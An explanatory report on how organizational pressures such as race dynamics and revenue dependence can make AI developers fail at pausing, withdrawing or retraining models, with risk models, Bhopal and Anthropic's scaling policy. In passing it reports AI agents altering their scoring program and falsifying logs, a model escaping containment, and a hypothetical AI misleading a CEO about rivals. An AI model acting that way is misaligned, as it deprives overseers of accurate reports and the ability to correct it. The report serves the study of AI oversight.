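# Organizational and commercial common causes behind failures of AI developers' correction decisions

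## The three correction decisions and what a common cause is

A company that develops advanced AI may discover that a model in training has broken out of its test environment, that a model already on sale has helped someone commit a serious crime, or that an update has left a model with a dangerous behavior. It can then make one or more of three correction decisions. It can pause scaling, which means stopping or delaying the training of more capable models until its safeguards are adequate. It can withdraw a deployed model, either entirely or for some users or functions. Or it can retrain the model that misbehaved. The same company, and often the same few people in it, makes all three decisions. An organizational common cause is a single condition inside the company that makes two or more of these decisions more likely to fail at the same time. Plausible candidates include dependence on income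 from a popular model and pressure from rivals.

Correction matters because nobody finds every fault before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why testing before release will miss some dangers. The testing tools are young, some harms appear only when a model interacts with real attackers or other software, and a deceptive model might behave well until the test is over. People also keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Correction is possible only while the developer still controls the model and is prepared to act. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them or a thief has copied them.

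### Pausing, withdrawing and retraining

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. A pause can therefore apply to only some runs. OpenAI paused for two reasons. In July, its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Tests also indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. Other developers promise pauses in their published safety policies, but *Evaluating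 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one such promise that didn't specify what would trigger the pause.

A decision of this size usually belongs to the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the August pause himself. He still expected a new model soon but said that the pause would affect later releases, as 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources toward safety. The largest sacrifice may be the ground a company loses while its rivals carry on, which nobody can price. Some commentators whom 刘 cites suspected that "paused for safety"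 could become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart, which makes it harder to count pauses as corrections.

Withdrawal can mean restricting a model as well as shutting it down. The mildest measures in O'Brien and colleagues' account are blocking particular users and capping the number of prompts a model accepts in an hour. Others remove functions, for example by filtering outputs that look like malware, reducing how much text the model can process at once or preventing it from browsing the web. A developer can also prohibit certain high-stakes uses. The most severe measure is shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to cutting the power and destroying the model and its associated data. A developer can combine these measures, such as by keeping the service open to a short list of safety-critical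 customers while closing it to everyone else.

Who decides on a withdrawal depends on its scale and on how fast the danger develops. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the job to a security operations center, a team on watch around the clock, which would pass serious cases up to the chief information security officer. Software could impose some restrictions automatically. In one of their hypothetical emergencies, the team lead shuts a model down before dawn, while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan allows it. They recommend that every developer put this authority in writing but don't specify how to divide it. One example they give of a trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The evidence might come from repeated tests of the deployed model, monitoring of its inputs and outputs, or reports from customers and journalists.

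The same framework gives several reasons a developer might hesitate to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks the products that customers have built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation. Income stops during the outage, and some customers switch permanently to a competitor. Contracts that promise a certain level of service can expose the company to legal claims. Developers also face a coordination problem, because a cautious firm bears these losses while a less cautious one picks up the business. If a freely available model soon reaches the same capability, the benefit of withdrawing will be smaller than the losses. Some reasons to hesitate are not selfish. In some industries a sudden loss of service could kill people, so the framework calls for fallback systems and for restrictions narrower than full shutdown.

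Companies have withdrawn AI models quickly in the past. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly a company would withdraw a model that thousands of firms have built into their operations.

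Withdrawal contains a problem by restricting access, but the developer still has to fix the model or give it up. Retraining means either training the model further, so that it refuses certain requests or loses a bad habit, or discarding a training run and starting again. *Deployment corrections* lists removing a dangerous capability by further training among the access restrictions, but it counts as retraining here because it changes the model itself. A developer retrains when it has evidence that the fault lies in the model and that a filter or an account ban will not contain it. Retraining takes time and experiment, because a repair can fail or create new faults. A repair can also seem more thorough than it is, since training on human feedback may steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

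Of the three decisions, outsiders know least about who makes the third. Research and product teams probably make most of it in small steps, with executives stepping in when the fix would mean discarding an expensive training run or missing a launch date. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release may follow hundreds of earlier decisions, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. A company can therefore fail to retrain without anyone explicitly deciding against it.

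A correction decision fails when the evidence available at the time called for a correction and the developer did not make it, or made it too late or too weakly. Failure is judged by that evidence and not by hindsight, so a developer that dismissed a clear warning has failed even if no harm followed, while one that weighed the evidence carefully and was unlucky has not.

### Ability and willingness

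Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, restrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. The distinction is close to that between ability and willingness. A company may have a working rollback, which puts the previous version of a model back into service, and decline to use it.

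A developer can also be willing to stop a model but lack a working way to do it. On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company showed it was willing to stop by halting training of its latest models that month, and it said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Organizational common causes affect a developer's willingness to act, so an engineering failure such as a broken kill switch is not one of them.

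The line between inability and unwillingness is not always clear, because a developer's earlier unwillingness can leave it unable to act later. O'Brien and colleagues expect that developers who dislike restricting access will also underinvest in the means of doing it, or set too high a threshold for using them. Classifying a failure therefore depends on what the company knew. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998), a study of accidents in hazardous industries, says that some gaps in a complex system will always escape notice, and that the crucial difference between organizations is what they do about the weaknesses they have already found. By that standard, an unforeseen fault in a kill switch is a failure of ability, while a fault that engineers reported and managers ignored for months is a failure of willingness, regardless of whether the switch worked when it was needed.

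### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Suppose a basement has two pumps to keep out floodwater, one of them a spare. If both run off the same power supply, a single power cut stops both. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

Both pumps can also stop for other reasons. In a cascade, the first pump breaks, the whole load falls on the second, and the second overheats. In a coincidence, a bearing wears out in one pump on the same night that a seal bursts in the other. The result is the same in every case, two dead pumps and a wet floor, but the cases differ in which measure would have saved the second pump. In the cascade, maintaining the first pump would have saved it. With the shared power supply, maintaining the first pump would have made no difference,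 and only a separate supply would have helped. In the coincidence, neither measure would have helped, because the second pump had a fault of its own.

A simple count of safeguards can be badly misleading when one event can disable several of them. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which had four safety mechanisms. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), the fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, which left a single low-voltage switch.

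The shared cause can be an organization's lapse as well as a physical object. When the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, assesses how much a lapse by a plant's operator has added to the risk of an accident, its analysts raise the failure probability of the affected component. If the same lapse could have affected all the redundant components in that system, they also raise the probability that those components fail together. In the regulator's experience, this second adjustment often accounts for much of the lapse's importance.

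AI developers also rely on defense in depth, which means having several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the technical methods for making AI safe might fail together. The same concern applies to correction decisions. Pausing, withdrawing and retraining look like separate defenses, handled by different teams at different points in a model's life. Reason argues that when defenses are this varied and scattered, only something equally widespread could weaken all of them, and that culture is the most likely candidate. He wrote about power stations and aircraft, and he reasoned from accident histories, without measurements. Money and ambition can influence a company just as widely, so considering only culture seems too narrow.

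Cascades and coincidences also occur inside AI companies. In a cascade, a developer might skip a round of retraining to meet a launch date. Customers then build products on the flawed model, which makes withdrawing it more expensive each month, and when the fault finally shows, the company is unwilling to pay for a withdrawal. In a coincidence, one team might misread a test result in the same week that another team delays a withdrawal because it misunderstood a service contract, with no connection between the two mistakes. An observer who knows only that a company failed twice cannot tell whether the failures were a cascade, a coincidence or the result of a common cause.

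### Three tests and four hard cases

A condition counts as an organizational common cause if it lies within the developer's finances, rules, habits or people, it affects at least two of the three correction decisions, and removing it would improve those decisions.

Conditions inside companies do decide what happens to AI projects. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organizations abandon AI systems or never build them, treats organizational dynamics as a separate category of factors, including revenue incentives and the backing of senior leaders. The second test excludes conditions that affect only one decision. A badly drafted refund clause, for example, makes withdrawal costly but has no bearing on training. The third test, the strictest, excludes conditions if fixing them for one decision would worsen another. Suppose a developer has assigned nearly all its safety staff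 to products already on the market. This condition lies inside the company and affects both withdrawal and pausing, but moving those people to the next training run would improve decisions about pausing and worsen decisions about withdrawal. If the underlying problem is the company's refusal to pay for enough safety staff, that refusal could pass the test.

A model that hides its faults can spoil all three decisions at once, since a company that sees nothing wrong has no reason to pause, withdraw or retrain. This has already happened in part. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, altered the program that scored them and falsified logs of their own activity during OpenAI's internal evaluations between May and July 2026. Such concealment is a common cause, but it lies in the model's behavior and so fails the first test. The episode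 also had an organizational side, because engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. How quickly staff follow up an odd signal depends on the company, and a habit of slow follow-up could pass all three tests.

A government order to suspend a model, such as the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models, does not count as a common cause here because it comes from outside the company. Such an order may affect several decisions, but whether or not it is wise, observers can't infer from it whether the company would have acted on its own.

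The launch of a rival's model is harder to classify. It is also an external event that no developer can remove, but two companies can respond to the same launch differently, one by cutting its testing short and the other by keeping to its schedule. The company's own part is the loss it expects if it slows down, together with the rules and bonuses that turn that expectation into decisions. Only this part can pass the tests for a common cause.

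The hardest case to classify is a chief executive who relies on the company's own AI for strategic advice. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes one who cuts safety testing short because the AI exaggerates how close a competitor is to a breakthrough. The story is fiction written for a risk survey, but the arrangement is easy to picture. The slant in the advice is model behavior, so it fails the first test. The reliance is organizational, because leaders have let one source shape their view of rivals, risks and costs without an independent check. If they consult the same AI about the next training run and about whether to pull a product, its errors affect both decisions, and a second source of advice would improve both. The reliance therefore passes the tests, even though the errors come from the AI.

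## How one pressure can change all three decisions

Pausing a training run, withdrawing a product and retraining a model are very different jobs, but a company can weigh all of them in the same way. Suppose it cares only about its own interests. It then makes a correction when

p × L > C

where p is the probability, as its decision-makers perceive it, of the harm that the correction would prevent, L is the loss that the company itself would bear if the harm occurred, and C is the cost of correcting. The product p × L is the company's expected loss from doing nothing.

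The American judge Learned Hand used the same inequality in 1947 as a test for negligence, but his L was the injury to the victims. A self-interested company counts only the part of that injury it bears through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Leaders who also care about the public act as if L were larger. The rule is useful even if nobody does the multiplication, as long as companies correct more readily when they see a greater danger to themselves and less readily when correcting costs more.

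### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer would lose $200 billion if one of its models caused a disaster. In one year it discovers three separate faults. The first requires retraining, which costs $3 billion, the second a pause in scaling, which costs $4 billion, and the third a withdrawal, which costs $6 billion. Based on the evidence, each fault has a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster. The expected loss from each fault is therefore $10 billion, which is more than any of the corrections costs, so the company makes all three.

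Now suppose that managers soften the engineers' warnings before passing them to the executives, who then believe the chance is 1 percent. The executives' estimate of the expected loss falls to $2 billion, which is less than the cheapest correction would cost, so the company makes no corrections. The faults are as dangerous as before and the corrections cost the same. All three decisions have failed, because the evidence inside the company still pointed to 5 percent.

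Competition can produce a different pattern. Suppose the warnings arrive intact, but every week of delay now loses customers to a rival, raising the costs to $9 billion for retraining, $12 billion for pausing and $15 billion for withdrawal. Only retraining still costs less than the expected loss of $10 billion, so the company retrains but neither pauses nor withdraws. The executives have judged the odds correctly, but their choices can still be failed corrections, because people outside the company face the same danger as before and L excludes most of their losses.

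| Decision | Original cost | Break-even p | Cost under competition | Break-even p under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $3 billion | 1.5% | $9 billion | 4.5% |
| Pausing | $4 billion | 2% | $12 billion | 6% |
| Withdrawal | $6 billion | 3% | $15 billion | 7.5% |

The company makes a correction only if the probability it perceives, p, is higher than the break-even value, C divided by L. At the original costs, a mild distortion that lowers p to 2.5 percent stops only the withdrawal, while a severe one stops all three corrections. A fall in L has the same effect. If the company expected to bear $100 billion of the damage, it would give up only the withdrawal, and at $50 billion it would give up all three corrections. All three decisions share p and L, but each has its own C, so a condition that works through C is a common cause only if it raises several costs together, as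 competition does here.

Two pressures can also do more together than either does alone. Suppose filtering lowers p only slightly, from 5 to 4 percent. This changes nothing at the original costs, because the expected loss of $8 billion still exceeds $6 billion. At the costs under competition, the same filtering stops the retraining, the only correction that competition alone had not stopped. An auditor who examined only the reporting of warnings would have called the filtering harmless. In real companies, competition and dependence on revenue probably act mostly on C, and safety culture mostly on p, while leaders' judgment affects how they weigh all three terms.

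### How often all three fail

In the worked example, a pressure either stops a correction or does not. A company's behavior is less predictable, so we can consider how often each decision fails. Suppose another invented company gets each of the three decisions wrong 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has occurred does not change the probability of another, all three decisions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. When one failure makes another more likely, Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls this a positive dependence.

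A shared pressure creates this dependence even if the decisions never influence one another directly. Let the company be in a pressured state 10 percent of the time. In that state each decision fails with probability 0.7, and otherwise with probability 0.033. Within either state, the failures are independent. Then:

- One given decision fails with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033, which is about 10 percent.
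- All three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.033³, which is about 3.4 percent.

Each decision fails exactly as often as before, but all three fail together 3.4 percent of the time, which is about 34 times as often. Nearly all of these joint failures occur in the pressured state. An auditor who checked the decisions one at a time would find the same 10 percent failure rate in both companies. Because its failures cluster, the company with the shared pressure even gets all three decisions right more often, about 82 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the company whose failures are independent.

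Because failures cluster, each one is also evidence that the company is in the pressured state. The probability of that state is 10 percent before any decision is observed, 70 percent after one failure (0.07 divided by 0.10), and 98 percent after two. The chance that the next decision fails rises from 10 percent to 50 percent after one failure and 69 percent after two. One sound correction lowers the probability of the pressured state to about 3 percent, and one failure together with one success leaves it at 42 percent. An outsider who saw a developer fail to withdraw a faulty model would therefore have good reason to examine its next scaling decision more closely.

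These results depend on how much the pressure raises the failure rate. If each decision fails 40 percent of the time under pressure, and the calm failure rate rises to 6.7 percent so that the overall rate stays at 10 percent, then all three fail 0.67 percent of the time. That is almost seven times the figure for independent failures. However, observing one failure raises the probability of the pressured state only to 40 percent, and observing two raises it to 80 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for an AI developer.

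The calculation also assumes that the company's state stays the same across all three decisions. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) describes a cycle in which an incident makes an organization vigilant, then the vigilance slowly fades. If a first failure alarms a company enough to change its habits, the second becomes less likely than the calculation implies. Decisions made a few weeks apart should therefore depend on each other more than decisions made a year apart with a scandal in between.

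The two-state company would reduce joint failures more by spending less time under pressure than by making better decisions when calm. Halving the failure rate in the calm state, for example with better checklists, lowers each decision's overall failure rate from 10 to 8.5 percent but leaves the joint rate at 3.4 percent. Halving the time spent in the pressured state lowers the joint rate to 1.7 percent.

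### Organizational factors in engineering risk analysis

Engineers of dangerous installations faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. Probabilistic risk analysis estimates how likely a system is to fail from the reliability of its parts and operators. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, Paté-Cornell (1990) argued that serious failures often stem from organizational errors, and that engineers favor technical fixes partly because of the way they analyze risk. Paté-Cornell added organizational errors to the analysis of steel-framed offshore platforms and found that better design review could make the platforms substantially more reliable, at about a hundredth of the cost of getting the same improvement by adding steel.

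Conventional analysis of the platforms assumed that builders followed the specifications, so extreme loads seemed the obvious danger. In *Management Errors and System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992) found that loads far beyond the design level accounted for only about 5 percent of the probability of failure. The rest of their analysis linked failure to decisions and errors in design, construction and operation. These estimates come from a model of one type of structure and concern the platforms' overall reliability more than the joint failure of separate defenses, but they support the idea that improving a shared process can cost less than strengthening the parts one by one.

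Evidence on joint failure comes from nuclear power. When the IAEA wrote its guidance, most available plant assessments had found that common cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. The simplest cases involve identical equipment. At one plant in 1999, all four emergency diesel generators were out of action because each had a switch in the wrong position. AI developers' correction decisions differ from one another, so cases where one organizational weakness disables dissimilar systems are more relevant. Ghosh and Apostolakis cite one in which poor "goal prioritization" led to the main hardware failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam release valve. They found such cases particularly troubling because risk assessments typically leave them out.

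In *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*, Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) tried to include organizational influences in risk analysis. Their method starts with each minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is just enough to cause an accident. A conventional analysis multiplies the frequency of the triggering event by the probability of each failure in the set, treating the failures as independent unless it models a specific link between them. WPAM recalculates the failure probabilities to account for organizational influences.

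Ghosh and Apostolakis explain that the analyst first records the work process behind each failure, the type of failure, the unit of staff involved and the component. The analyst then scores how closely any two failures match on each of these. The score for work process is 1 if both failures arise from the same process and 0 otherwise. For type of failure, two similar human errors score 1, two dissimilar human errors 0.5, and two dissimilar hardware faults 0.01. Experts supply weights for the organizational factors that matter most to each type of failure, such as communication or training. The analyst uses these scores and weights to calculate a new, usually higher, probability that the second failure accompanies the first.

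In a case study with preliminary estimates, accounting for the organizational links roughly doubled the estimated frequency of core damage. That is far less than the 34-fold increase in the invented company, probably in part because the reactor figure covers every route to core damage, including many that the organization hardly affects, while the 34-fold figure covers only the case in which everything fails. The total can therefore increase modestly even when particular combinations of failures become much more frequent.

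The doubling rests on expert judgment, and nobody has confirmed it against accident records. Ghosh and Apostolakis found no agreement on how to include organizational factors in risk assessments and doubted that the data existed to do it well. More than a decade later, Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues considered the evidence linking organizations to accidents overwhelming, but they still found that standard assessments lacked explicit models of organizational performance (*Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*). Engineering therefore offers good evidence that organizational factors are linked to accidents, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of that link at an AI company.

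A near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how several terms of the decision rule can shift in one organization. In 2002, inspectors found that leaking boric acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure in places. Warning signs had appeared in different parts of the plant for years, including clogged air filters and deposits that crews could not fully clean off the lid, but nobody had connected them. In late 2001, the regulator was preparing to order a shutdown for inspection, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February 2002. The operator's own investigation, which Ghosh and Apostolakis summarize, found that staff had classed symptoms as less serious than they were, and that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. Underrating symptoms lowers p. Bonuses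 for production make a shutdown more expensive for the people who would have to order it. The investigators could not determine how much each contributed.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal that stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The plant had several safeguards that worked in different ways. Refrigeration was supposed to keep the liquid cold enough to slow any such reaction, a scrubber was supposed to neutralize escaping gas, and a flare was supposed to burn it. On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank that held about 40 tons of the chemical. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the refrigeration unit had no coolant, the scrubber was off and the flare had been out of action for three months. The gas that escaped killed an estimated 3,800 people immediately,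 and some estimates for the first few days are as high as 10,000.

Other defenses were also weak. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) adds that a water curtain meant to react with escaping gas was corroding and too small for a release of this size. JPT's *Bhopal*, an analysis by a former Union Carbide employee, says the tank was about 70 percent full, although the plant's procedures set a limit of 50 percent.

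Each safeguard was unavailable for its own immediate reason, which makes the failures look like a coincidence. Staff shut down the refrigeration after a pump seal failed, as a safety measure by JPT's account. The flare had a corroded pipe. According to Union Carbide's own investigation, quoted on the campaign page *UCC’s Report*, the scrubber went on standby on October 23, after production of the chemical stopped. Broughton puts the scrubber's shutdown about three weeks later.

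The plant's financial losses lay behind these separate reasons. It was running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July 1984 its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. JPT's analysis traces cuts in staff and maintenance to the losses. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* likewise lists cuts in staffing, pay, training and the upkeep of safeguards, including the refrigeration. The decision rule suggests why a planned closure might weaken every safeguard at once. A manager who expects to run a plant for only a few more months sees less chance of needing the flare, but repairing it costs the same as before.

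A West Virginia plant with a similar design and the same parent company provides a rough comparison. Broughton reports that its safety equipment and procedures were far better. But better finances were not its only difference from the Bhopal plant, and it had its own toxic release in 1985 that put about 100 people in hospital. Bhopal is also famous because everything failed there, so it cannot show how often money-losing plants keep their safeguards working.

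How the water got in remains disputed. According to the JPT article, a disgruntled worker probably put it there, while Broughton reports that numerous independent sources rejected Union Carbide's claims of sabotage. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) offers an explanation that starts with an earlier attempt to save money. The company's design standard called for stainless steel, but the builders used cheaper carbon steel for the tank's vent pipes. A steady flow of nitrogen kept moist air out of the pipes and prevented rust. When the transfer pumps proved unreliable, operators began using nitrogen pressure to push the chemical out of the tank, which interrupted that flow. The pipes rusted, rust deposits blocked them, and staff began washing them with water. Each workaround solved an immediate problem, but the washing brought water close to a chemical that must never touch it.

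Sabotage would explain the water but not the condition of the safeguards. Working safeguards might not have prevented the disaster, though. According to JPT's analysis, the gas probably flowed through the scrubber at four or five times the rate it could handle. Refrigeration might have mattered more. Union Carbide's investigators found that the tank had been at 15 to 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 0, and concluded that staff would have had considerably more time to act at the lower temperature.

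Bhopal also shows that a company's own loss can be far smaller than the harm it causes. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, and its shares rose 7 percent on the news. Broughton notes that compensation at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestos victims would have exceeded the $10 billion that the company was worth and insured for. Union Carbide had other losses besides the settlement, but a company cannot lose much more than it owns, so L is limited however large the harm is. An AI developer whose losses are limited in this way would undervalue all three corrections, even if its executives judged every probability correctly.

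### When one correction can replace another

The worked example used three separate faults, but a company could often deal with a single fault in more than one way. The main objection to treating the decisions as a set is therefore that they can substitute for one another. A firm that can withdraw a model quickly and cheaply has less reason to pause before building it, and may be right not to. Its failure to pause would then make a withdrawal more likely, whereas a common cause would make both pausing and withdrawal less likely.

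The decision rule can account for this, because p covers only the harm that a correction would prevent. Suppose the company with $200 billion at stake has a new model with a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster. Pausing beforehand would remove all 5 percentage points of risk, and withdrawing the model at the first sign of trouble would remove 4. If the company is certain to withdraw the model when necessary, pausing would remove only 1 more percentage point. That reduction is worth $2 billion, less than the $4 billion a pause costs, so it is sensible for the company to carry on.

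Observers can therefore misread a developer's decision not to pause. In the two-state calculation, one failure raised the probability of the pressured state from 10 to 70 percent. If observers also count sensible substitutions as failures, so that a calm company appears to fail 20 percent of the time instead of 3.3 percent, the same observation raises the probability only to 28 percent. Observers need to know what other corrections a developer had ready before they count its decision not to pause as a failure.

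Substitution does much less to reduce the chance that all three corrections fail, because nearly all of that chance comes from the pressured state. Suppose a calm company always makes the third correction after failing at the other two. The joint failure rate stays at 3.4 percent. Now suppose substitution also works under pressure, so that two failures halve the chance of a third from 70 to 35 percent. The joint rate falls to 1.7 percent, still 17 times the rate for independent failures. To reach the independent rate of 0.1 percent, a pressured company that had already failed at two corrections would have to fail at the third only about 2 percent of the time.

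The value of the company's plan to withdraw later also depends on its willingness to carry it out. In the example, pausing is worth its cost whenever the chance that the company will actually withdraw is below 75 percent. Over the long run, the two-state company makes a needed withdrawal 90 percent of the time, so a manager who relied on that average would decide against the pause. Under pressure, the company does so only 30 percent of the time. Withdrawal then removes only 1.2 of the 5 percentage points, and pausing would prevent the other 3.8, worth $7.6 billion. Relying on later withdrawal instead of pausing is therefore a mistake when the company is under pressure, which is also when it most needs a second defense.

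The JPT article describes the same weakness at Bhopal, where different people seem to have disabled different safeguards at different times. Each could have believed that the remaining safeguards would provide enough protection, and possibly no one knew that all of them were out of service.

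## Race pressure on the developer

Race pressure is the competitive position a developer expects to lose to rivals if it slows down. It mainly raises C, the cost of correcting. A pause gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and a withdrawal gives them customers. Retraining uses computing power and weeks of work that could have gone into the next model, so a developer in a hurry will prefer a quick patch, such as a filter on the model's outputs, even when the fault lies in the model itself.

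The three costs do not always rise together. A rival that is close behind in research but has no comparable product on sale raises the cost of a pause and hardly affects the cost of a withdrawal. Race pressure is most clearly a common cause when rivals are close in both research and sales. The pressure also depends on what executives believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### What race models predict

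In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures how much it minds losing.

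Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also raises the probability of disaster by ε if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

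The paper also solves the model for teams that know more about each other. With μ set to 1, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams both raise the risk, although extra teams can lower it when winning depends much more on capability than on cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. More information about capabilities also raises the risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. The narrower its lead, the fewer precautions it takes.

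These teams choose their safety level, s, only once, so none of them discovers a fault and then has to decide whether to correct it. But s stands for every precaution a team might take, and the same few quantities lower all those precautions together, as a common cause would.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm would itself suffer in a catastrophe, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm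 whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that four firms can each race to build AGI for a prize of $100 billion. Whoever wins, there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs every firm $300 billion. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or minus $20 billion. But if the other three race anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $90 billion, while one that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose only $72.5 billion. The firm therefore joins, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

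The models differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In an earlier model by one of the same authors (Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The more robust result is that each firm keeps the whole benefit of getting ahead but bears only part of the harm.

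*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race between three labs that has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay raises everyone's chance of survival by about 9 percent in relative terms. Labs choosing a pace together would accept it for a relative increase of about 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would devote half their computing power to research, so these figures illustrate race pressure but do not measure it.

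### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

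The promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The broader second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

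Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. They also include a roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. The most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, moved to the industry recommendations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

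An appendix on competitors sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.
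- Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary.
- A rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

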